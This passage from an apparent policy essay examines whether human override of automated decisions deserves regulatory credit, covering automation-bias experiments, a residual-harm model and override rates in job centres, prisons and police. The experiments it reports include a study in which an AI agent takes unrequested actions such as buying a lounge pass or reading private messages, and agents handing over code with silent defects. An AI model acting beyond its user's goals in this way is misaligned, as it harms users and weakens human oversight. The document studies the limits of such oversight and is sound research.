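Opponents of credit can accept that reviewers catch mistakes and still object to letting a reviewer replace other protections, because those protections deal with different errors. If software applies the wrong income rule to 10,000 claims, a tester has to find the fault only once, while caseworkers have to catch it in every claim.

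### Rewarding companies that keep people involved

Another argument for credit is that companies otherwise have a financial reason to remove human reviewers. Between January and March 2020, YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos, 5.7 million of them after automated flagging. Crootof and colleagues argue that using people for this work would cost too much, and that when the law doesn't address human involvement, companies therefore remove people from any process that runs faster or cheaper without them. A company that keeps its reviewers pays wages that its competitors save, and lighter regulatory duties could make up the difference.

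Developers respond to such rewards. When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, a hospital alarm for a life-threatening reaction to infection, its team worked closely with officials to make sure the tool counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. But developers aim to meet whatever test the law sets. Suppose an exemption saves a lender £200,000 a year in testing and paperwork. A clerk who approves every automated refusal costs £30,000, and a team that reads every file costs £300,000. The lender will hire the clerk if that is enough to qualify. If the rule requires the team, the lender will do the testing and hire nobody, because the team costs more than the exemption saves. Credit produces effective review only if the rule disqualifies reviewers like the clerk and the exemption saves more than the team costs.

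*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the same objection to laws that restrict "solely" automated decisions. Green doubts that requiring "meaningful" involvement solves the problem, because the policies he studied never define the word precisely enough to determine whether a particular review qualifies.

Even under a more precise definition, such as California's, it is hard for a regulator to establish that reviewers are able to override the system. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for AI-assisted services, points out that the output doesn't show whether they have this ability. A correct loan decision looks the same whether or not anyone could have corrected a wrong one. Regulators can see that a company assigned and trained staff, but Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers this a poor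 proxy. He argues that a provider can certify the ability only by promising to pay if its work fails. Such a promise puts the cost of failure on the provider, which knows the most about its own reviewers, but it is worth little if the provider cannot pay.

A legislature can also require the override, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, and still keep the testing. Supporters of credit could reply that a requirement sets only a minimum and that companies need a reason to do better. That is a fair argument for credit that grows with measured performance, but not for a fixed reward for having a reviewer.

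### Responsibility and the moral crumple zone

An override also keeps a person answerable for the decision. A patient harmed by an AI system's bad advice can ask the doctor why she followed it, which gives the doctor a reason to check the advice first. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person with the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision may legitimately bear responsibility for it.

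Many reviewers lack one or more of these. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly hold someone responsible for an action when that person had limited control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator in Elish's cases absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and, as Crootof and colleagues add, the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

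Green describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated properly. But the chief and the vendors had far more influence over how many false matches reached detectives.

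Regulatory credit for override could worsen the problem of reviewers being blamed for a company's mistakes. A company that earns lighter duties by adding a reviewer benefits again if a court holds the reviewer liable for the company's mistake. Crootof and colleagues point out that neither benefit depends on the reviewer being effective. The reviewer needs only enough nominal control for blame to seem reasonable.

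Several writers would answer the objection by shifting liability. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, proposes moving it from the people in the loop to those outside the loop whose choices shape the product. Green would reduce an operator's accountability where the agency should not have used the algorithm, or where nobody could reasonably have overseen it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a computer science analysis of how these set-ups fail, also calls for the law to recognise which ones work and to avoid "scapegoating" the person in the loop, since many failures are outside that person's control.

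These reforms would deal with much of the unfairness. They might also improve the review, because a company that pays for its reviewers' mistakes has a reason to give the reviewers more time. But the reforms are not evidence that reviewers catch enough errors to justify credit.

### Green's survey and the legitimation argument

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other official policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they require the overseer to do.

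| Approach | Policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition |

He found the documents by searching legislation, research and news, and ten of them concern American risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare. The counts therefore describe his collection more accurately than the world's laws. Still, none of the policies required anyone to test, before deployment, whether people could work with the algorithm as intended.

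Green objects that, according to most research, people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also objects that oversight policies legitimise bad systems by persuading officials and the public that a flawed algorithm is safe because someone can overrule it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, but it let judges use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning. If the score isn't allowed to change sentences, judges have no reason to look at it, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

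He overstates the contradiction, because a score could change the outcome of a few close cases without deciding any case by itself. But the court's solution depended on judges spotting bad scores, and the court did not ask how often they do.

Human review can also protect a system from legal challenge. In 2017 Houston teachers won a due process claim against an algorithm that rated their work, because they could not find out how it calculated the ratings. Crootof and colleagues observe that adding a human decision-maker makes such claims harder to bring. A school district could therefore strengthen its position in court by having a manager sign each rating, even if it kept the same secret formula.

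One reply is that every safeguard makes a system easier to defend, which is no reason to reject safeguards such as brakes on cars. This reply succeeds where the override works, so this part of the dispute depends on evidence of whether overrides work. Green also argues that even perfect oversight would legitimise systems that violate rights, such as police facial recognition used for mass surveillance. That is a reason to ban such systems, and a legislature could do so while still giving credit for override in other areas, such as radiology.

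### Institutional oversight

Green proposes to move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution that adopts the algorithm. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would publish a written justification. It would first check whether the law should prohibit the use altogether, then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, because too much human intervention could make the results worse.

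If the plan includes human oversight, the agency would have to show that the oversight works. Green suggests starting with experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the practitioners who will use the tool. The agency would also plan how to monitor overrides after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the proposal. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already follows a similar procedure for surveillance technology, discussing a department's report in an open meeting and voting on it.

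Under this approach, before launching a system that flags requests for benefit advances, the DWP would have to show that caseworkers who see the flags make better decisions than caseworkers who don't. Having a caseworker review each flagged request would not be enough.

Green's proposal has drawbacks. Experiments and hearings take time, during which claimants may face a slower or less accurate manual process. A council can also approve a bad system, and its vote would probably legitimise the system more than a caseworker's signature does. But Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency, by presuming that oversight is ineffective until the agency produces evidence that it works. A rule that gives credit for the mere possibility of override presumes that oversight works without requiring that evidence.

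### Designing the person's job

Crootof and colleagues are less sceptical about human involvement but more critical of how legislators specify it. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator sees that software is fast but inflexible and that people are slow but sensible, and adds a person hoping to get the best of both. The combination can as easily be slow and inflexible, because the person and the software affect each other.

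"Humans in the Loop" first recommends deciding what the person is for, and identifies nine roles that need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision to the person affected only needs to understand it. Other roles include protecting dignity, slowing a process down, preserving a job and taking the blame. A union might want a driver in an automated lorry to save the job, while the manufacturer tells the regulator that the driver is there for safety. If the law then relaxes its safety rules because of the driver, it gives credit for a safety role that nobody designed the job to fill.

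The article also suggests a form of credit. A company that gives a well-defended account of the person's role could earn a safe harbour, meaning less scrutiny, while one that refuses to give an account or misdescribes the role could face fines. This would make companies commit to a claim that others can check. The scheme would still need a test of performance, since a company can describe a reviewer's job accurately and staff it badly.

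American railway regulation, for example, covers the design of the operator's job. Systems that stop trains automatically must warn the operator well before she has to act and tell her what they are doing and why, and designers must put displays close to the controls that affect them. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with what happens in service. Crootof and colleagues concede that such heavy regulation will not be worth the cost in every setting. If making a lender's reviewers effective would cost more than testing its software thoroughly, the lender should probably test the software.

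### An illustrative model of residual harm

A simple model shows how much the harm argument depends on details. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. The expected harm that remains for each output, once a person can override it, is:

Residual harm = eH(1 − ntaw) + (1 − e)fK

When a person can override the system, the total harm is the harm from errors the person fails to correct plus the harm the person adds by overriding correct outputs.

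| Term | Meaning | What could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of outputs that are wrong | Tests against known answers |
| H | Harm from each uncorrected error | Records of what happened to those affected |
| n | Chance that the person notices an error | Trials that include known errors |
| t | Chance of having enough time, after noticing | Workloads, and the delay before harm occurs |
| a | Chance of having authority, given notice and time | Procedures as staff actually follow them |
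| w | Chance of acting, given all of these | What staff do, and what happens to those who override |
| f | Share of correct outputs the person wrongly overrides | Later checks of rejected outputs |
| K | Harm from each wrongful override | Cost of the resulting delay, refusal or accident |

Suppose the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and each uncorrected error does 100 units of harm. Without an override, the expected harm is 5 units per output. If n, t, a and w are each 0.8 for a reviewer, the reviewer corrects only 41 per cent of the errors, because the four values are multiplied together. That reduces the harm from errors to 2.95 units. If the reviewer also overrides 2 per cent of correct outputs, and each of these mistakes does 100 units of harm, that adds 1.90 units. The total is about 4.85 units, 3 per cent less than without an override.

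The reviewer in this example overrides about 3.9 per cent of outputs, and nearly half of those overrides are mistakes. Correct outputs are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so the reviewer does more good than harm only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

Small changes reverse the result. If a backlog halves the chance of having enough time, residual harm rises to 5.88, which is worse than having no reviewer. The result also reverses if the company uses its credit to skip some testing and the error rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent, because harm is then 5.42 even with the original reviewer. A better system, with an error rate of 1 per cent, does 1 unit of harm per output unsupervised and 2.57 with the same reviewer. Bauer argues that the capacity to oversee a system also decays when the system is good, which would lower n and increase the harm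 further.

Override performs much better in the model when a mistaken intervention does little harm. If someone stops a driverless train unnecessarily, the passengers arrive late. Setting K at 1 instead of 100 reduces residual harm to 2.97, a fall of about 40 per cent. For a ship's gun, K is very large, because a crew that wrongly stops it may let a missile through. A regulator can often estimate K before anyone uses the product, so it is a sensible place to start when deciding whether to consider credit.

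A rule that checks only for a stop button measures none of the eight terms. It rules out one reason w could be zero, the lack of a control, but does not establish whether anyone will have reason, time or permission to use that control. On the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, the notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. That was a problem with n. American doctors who consult NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, have a problem with w. The company behind it insists that the score does not replace their diagnosis, but a doctor who prescribes to a high-risk patient risks prosecution.

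The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but people may notice the worst ones more easily, which would make the override more valuable. It also ignores dignity and explanation, which may justify having a person decide even if accuracy doesn't improve. But those benefits are a poor reason to excuse a company from safety testing.

Anyone who wants credit on grounds of harm therefore needs evidence about both f and n from people with a realistic workload. Experiments can supply both, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong. Records from working systems usually give only the override rate, which mixes good overrides with bad ones. Accident investigations can show where a person lacked time, authority or willingness to act, but not how often that happens, because investigators rarely examine cases where the override worked.

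## Experiments on whether people correct a faulty system

Well before the current wave of AI, psychologists planted errors in automated systems to see whether people would correct them. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that announced events and told them how to respond, while the other half relied on their instruments. According to Aviation Today (2000), the researchers told both groups that the instruments were completely reliable and warned the first group that the computer was not.

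Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes how each student had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, while using a joystick to follow a moving target. The computer failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction about six others. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65 per cent, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

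The computer announced 94 per cent of events, but these students put the figure at 81 per cent on average. Although they underestimated its reliability, they still followed its incorrect instructions when the correct reading was on the same screen.

The group with the computer nevertheless performed better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for the group without it. It gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where the computer was faulty. An airline could reasonably buy such an aid based on these results, but they are not evidence that the students were an effective safeguard, because the benefit came from the computer being right most of the time.

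Professional pilots did no better in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, when a warning system announced an engine fire that had not happened. Aviation Today reports that nearly all of them shut the engine down, although they knew five other fire indicators were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A regulator who asks an organisation how its staff would handle a faulty output may likewise get a sincere but wrong answer.

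### Radiologists and a wrong suggestion

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with AI in medicine, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The test involved 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, with a mix of correct and incorrect suggestions, according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*.

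AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports how often each group chose the correct category. RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, gives the group sizes.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
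| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to reach the right answer despite a wrong suggestion, but they still got most of those scans wrong. That group had only five people, so its 45.5 per cent accuracy is a rough estimate. These figures also don't show how often the radiologists would have misjudged the same scans without a suggestion, so the AI may not account for the whole drop in accuracy.

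Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right. If the AI were right 95 times in 100, the least experienced group would score about 77 per cent overall and the most experienced about 80 per cent. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy could replace its senior readers with junior ones and see little change until the software started to fail. The AI Act's requirement for competent overseers therefore makes sense, but competence alone would leave many errors uncorrected.

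### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

In a 2023 experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, the fault was discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much of a small loan to repay. They trained AI models on the results. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people.

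Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which discriminated, as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed that preference but not their bias over nationality, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and also shifted their choices against Italians.

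Yet these people often overrode the AI. Even when its grades for two applicants differed by two points, they picked the applicant with the higher grade only about 55 per cent of the time. Their rejections did not target the discrimination, and the biased grades still affected who got the job or the loan. An inspector who saw staff reject 45 of every 100 recommendations would probably conclude that they were thinking for themselves, and in a sense they were. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the frequent overriding as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

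EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the claim of insufficiency well. It also gave participants a small financial reason to go along with a biased grade, because they earned more when their chosen applicants performed well, and following either model would have raised most people's earnings. This incentive may be realistic, since participants in follow-up interviews put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

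People may also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, gave people a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Members of the public followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

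A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to algorithms, and it found no selective deference either. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to such bias. The evidence for selective deference therefore comes from the public, not officials. If it occurs in a benefits office, staff would correct wrongful flags on some claimants and confirm them on others, and a single office-wide override rate would not show this difference.

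### Comparing the pair with either one alone

The value of an override depends partly on how well the software and the person would each do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, which is close to what a regulator would call approval.

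Hedges' g expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). In a typical experiment, using only the better of the two would therefore have been more accurate than combining them.

The result depended heavily on which of them was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, involving a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy, illustrate this:

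| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers help most when they could do the job better than the software, but that is when an organisation has the least reason, apart from cost, to use the software. AI has improved a lot since June 2023, so probably many more tasks now resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task.

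Berger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the poor average result arises because researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn to work with an AI. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed studies of clinicians using language models and found that clinician and model together did not always beat the model alone. The quality of documentation improved, but rates of factual error remained at about 26 to 36 per cent. They consider the evidence preliminary.

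### People supervising language models and agents

A wrong answer from a language model can be more convincing than a wrong gauge reading because it is written in fluent prose. OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026) describes a French and Italian study in which people received flawed AI answers. Their accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent. Their confidence more than doubled, and their willingness to admit ignorance fell from 44 to 3 per cent, which would give them little reason to check the answers.

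Agents pose a different problem because they hand over finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the defect was silent, meaning the code passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

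Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Fix rates rose with skill, from 17 per cent among beginners to 57 per cent among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Laziness does not explain most of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where those efforts failed:

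- In 23 cases the checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code.
- In 5 cases the participant tested a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect.
- In 5 cases the participant produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.
- In 4 cases the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero, but the participant first had to realize that the code might mishandle refunds.

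This matters for any law that depends on whether a review took place, such as California's privacy rules. A log of what these participants opened and ran would have shown extra checking in 92 per cent of cases, but they corrected fewer than half of the faults.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking travel. The day's goals required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond those goals, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

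| Arrangement | Participants | Average requests for a decision | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model reviews actions and refers doubtful ones to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person sets standing rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

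The reviewing model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person every time, but people still let nearly half of them through. Standing rules performed worst, mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under this arrangement. Participants still reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements.

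Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. When every action needed approval, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had requested the call, but few travellers would mind it. Excluding it raises the share blocked from 60 to 68 per cent. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, which makes comparisons between that group and the others a little less reliable.

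The group that had to approve each action also blocked about 6 per cent of the actions it should have allowed, so people were about ten times as likely to stop an unrequested action as a required one. That was a good result here, where nearly two in five actions were unrequested. It would not be enough in the residual-harm model's example, where the error rate is 5 per cent, both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and people would need to be 19 times as likely to stop a wrong action as a right one to do more good than harm.

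### Training, explanations and other remedies

Skitka's team tested several remedies on 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. The team told some students that they could verify the computer's instructions and others that they must. It taught a third group about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to prevent them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

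The lesson about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Orders to verify, the on-screen reminder and a second crew member made no reliable difference. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the computer failed to announce them. The AI Act's requirement to help overseers remain aware of automation bias therefore has some experimental support, but students who had the lesson still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

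The second crew member's failure is only weak evidence against the Act's rule that two people separately verify a biometric match, because the co-pilot in the experiment was doing multiplication problems while watching the same screen as the pilot.

The evidence that explanations help is weaker than their popularity in regulation suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected the performance of people working with AI. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and lenders could see how the generic model graded each characteristic, including gender, but its bias still influenced them.

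Explanations may still help when they make an answer quick to check, which is the idea behind the FDA's exclusion for software whose basis a doctor can review. But checking a list of forty weighted factors could take longer than making the original decision.

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them decide first or give a reason why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that these measures reduce overreliance more than explanations do, but that people find the most effective ones frustrating and cumbersome. An office under pressure would therefore be tempted to switch off what seem to be its most effective measures.

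The effect of delays is harder to judge, though it seems plausible that a forced pause would help. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) explored deliberate obstacles to the use of language models. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. But repairing a defect takes time, so some of the difference arose after they had found it. People might not use a forced delay, such as a five-minute lock on the "approve" button, to check the system's work.

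Money has a larger effect. Shimabukuro (2026), a secondhand account of experiments by Shaw and Nave, reports that financial incentives raised the share of faulty AI answers that people overrode from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, which still left most of them uncorrected. Accountability may also help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they expect to answer for their decisions, and more when tasks are complex and time is short. An employer that pays caseworkers by the number of files they close gives them an incentive to accept faulty answers.

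Feedback looks promising, although the evidence is thin. After the first three programming tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Their checks were better aimed and they understood the results more often, though they did not check more often. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may account for part of the gain. The result fits the argument of Berger and colleagues about learning, and the recruiters and lenders complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. Many real reviewers don't find out either. A caseworker who wrongly confirms a refusal, for example, may learn of the mistake only if the claimant appeals.

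### What planted errors can and cannot measure

Researchers running an experiment can count missed errors and wrongly rejected outputs, and can also include a group that works without the software. Skitka's team used such a group to establish that the students had not simply failed to watch their gauges. Records from a working office rarely allow that comparison. A well-run experiment therefore measures its participants' ability to catch a given kind of error with a given display and amount of time.

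Errors in these experiments can be much more frequent than on the job, which is one reason the results don't show how people will behave after months of work. In the flight simulator, the computer failed about once every five and a half minutes. The coding agent's first attempt was defective in four tasks out of six. By contrast, a caseworker who reviews 50 flags a day, using software that makes a serious mistake in one case out of 500, would encounter a mistake about once every two working weeks, after correctly agreeing with the software hundreds of times.

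Vigilance may fade much faster than that. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Laboratory experiments probably overstate how often people correct a faulty system because errors are frequent, but they may also understate it because the stakes are low. One of the programmers said the tasks felt too unimportant to be worth much effort. Another suspected a trap after failing a task and checked the rest more carefully, which an ordinary employee would have no reason to do. It is hard to know which effect is larger, and the balance surely varies between jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on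 the task, the interface and accountability.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) calls for evaluations of clinical software that are more realistic than tests of whether doctors accept good advice and reject bad advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied decisions that people made when an algorithm's scores really were wrong. This approach avoids artificial errors, but it works only if someone later discovers the fault.

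The choice of error can matter as much as the setting. Dissanayake's participants fixed the silent defect 75 per cent of the time in the billing task but only 8 per cent of the time in the hardest one. The researchers had not expected so wide a gap, and their pilot tests had not shown it. A company that wanted to show that its reviewers were effective could therefore get almost any result it liked by choosing the defects. A regulator that accepted such tests would need to control which errors they included, preferably by using mistakes the system had already made.

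## Records of how often people override deployed systems

Published override rates for deployed systems range from under 4 per cent in Polish job centres to over 90 per cent for some hospital alerts. Few of the underlying records show how many of the systems' outputs were wrong.

### Reading an override rate

Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs and staff override five of them, a rate of 0.5 per cent. If 100 of the outputs are wrong, staff have corrected at most 5 per cent of the errors. If only five are wrong, staff may have corrected all of them, or they may have overridden five correct outputs and corrected none.

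The general relation is short:

Share of errors corrected = rp / e

Here r is the override rate, p is the share of overrides that were right, and e is the share of the system's outputs that were wrong. Since p can't exceed 1, staff could have corrected at most r/e of the errors.

Most agencies know only r, the override rate. To find p, the share of overrides that were right, someone has to check the overridden cases. To find e, the error rate among accepted outputs, someone has to check a random sample of the cases that staff accepted. Suppose the agency does both, and finds that four of the five overrides were right and that six of 200 accepted outputs were wrong. At that 3 per cent error rate, the 995 accepted outputs contain about 30 errors. Staff corrected another four, so they caught four of about 34 errors, or 12 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly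 be anywhere from 6 to 27 per cent, but the agency would still know that its staff miss most errors.

An agency has little reason to check accepted cases, because they are closed and most of the people affected haven't complained. The checker also needs to establish the right answer without relying on the software's output. This is straightforward for a miscalculated payment but much harder for a prediction, because the decision can change the outcome. If a prison refuses to release a man because software rated him dangerous, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended.

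If a regulator required a minimum override rate, an organisation could meet it by making the software flag more trivial cases, which staff would then dismiss.

### Job centres, prisons and police

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. People in profile III could get very little. The program scored the answers to 24 questions and recommended a profile. A caseworker entered 16 of the answers during an interview and made the final choice of profile, but had to justify it only when it differed from the recommendation. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a study of how caseworkers oversaw the program, reports that they corrected fewer than 4 per cent of profiles.

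GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job-centre staff called the program useless for their everyday work. In practice, many of them still left the decision to the computer, while others sometimes adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person.

Some caseworkers also entered false answers to get the result they wanted. If a caseworker expected an honest answer to put someone in profile III, she could choose a different answer and get profile II without writing a justification. The record would show that she agreed with the system even though she had overridden it, so the official rate understates how often staff disagreed.

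Nobody knows what share of the profiles was wrong. The labour ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60 per cent of people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others, without statistically analysing their needs. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, the actual shares were 2 per cent in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. Formal corrections to 4 per cent of profiles could have fixed at most 40 per cent of the errors if one profile in ten was wrong, and at most 12 per cent if a third were wrong.

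Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, harm themselves, be violent in prison or break the terms of temporary release. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter risk factors, from which the program calculates a level of risk. About a hundred "validators" then decide whether that level fits. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated in an interview for AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' decision matches the program's in 95 per cent of cases, "if not more", but this is not a published count.

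*Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by Dribia Data Research, gives some error rates for RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. For violent reoffending, the full version of the tool gave a low or medium rating to 72 per cent of those who went on to reoffend and a high rating to about 10 per cent of those who did not. The auditors put reoffending at roughly 5 per cent.

Out of 1,000 prisoners, then, about 50 would reoffend violently, and the tool would fail to rate 36 of them as high-risk. It would also rate as high-risk about 94 of the 950 who would not. That makes about 130 wrong ratings. If validators change at most 5 per cent of the 1,000 ratings, they could correct at most 50 of the wrong ones, or 38 per cent.

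The true share is probably much lower, because some of the changes will be mistakes and others will only move a prisoner between low and medium. But it would be unfair to blame validators for all 130, since a high rating means that reoffending is more likely, not certain, and no reviewer could have foreseen every case. The audit also examined only the program's ratings. The calculation combines two periods, because Camps gave his estimate some years before the audit.

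Even the error rate is easy to misread. AlgorithmWatch, using an official report from 2014, says that 82 per cent of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. Eticas Foundation, apparently using the same data, says that 42.7 per cent of prisoners rated medium or high did not reoffend. Eticas seems to have swapped the two groups, because its figure closely matches AlgorithmWatch's figure for the share of non-reoffenders who were rated medium or high. An agency that made the same mistake when estimating e would greatly underestimate how many errors there were for its reviewers to find.

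Spain's police have a similar tool, VioGén, which assesses the risk of further violence against women who report abuse. Cueto Santa Eugenia (2025) examines it and RisCanvi as Spain's two main examples of predictive software in criminal justice. Officials told The New York Times in 2024 that officers accepted VioGén's risk scores about 95 per cent of the time. An officer who wrongly raises a score uses up police time, but one who wrongly accepts a low score may leave a woman without protection. An override rate is therefore of little use for judging whether officers make women safer unless it separates increases from reductions.

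### Doctors and judges who often disagree

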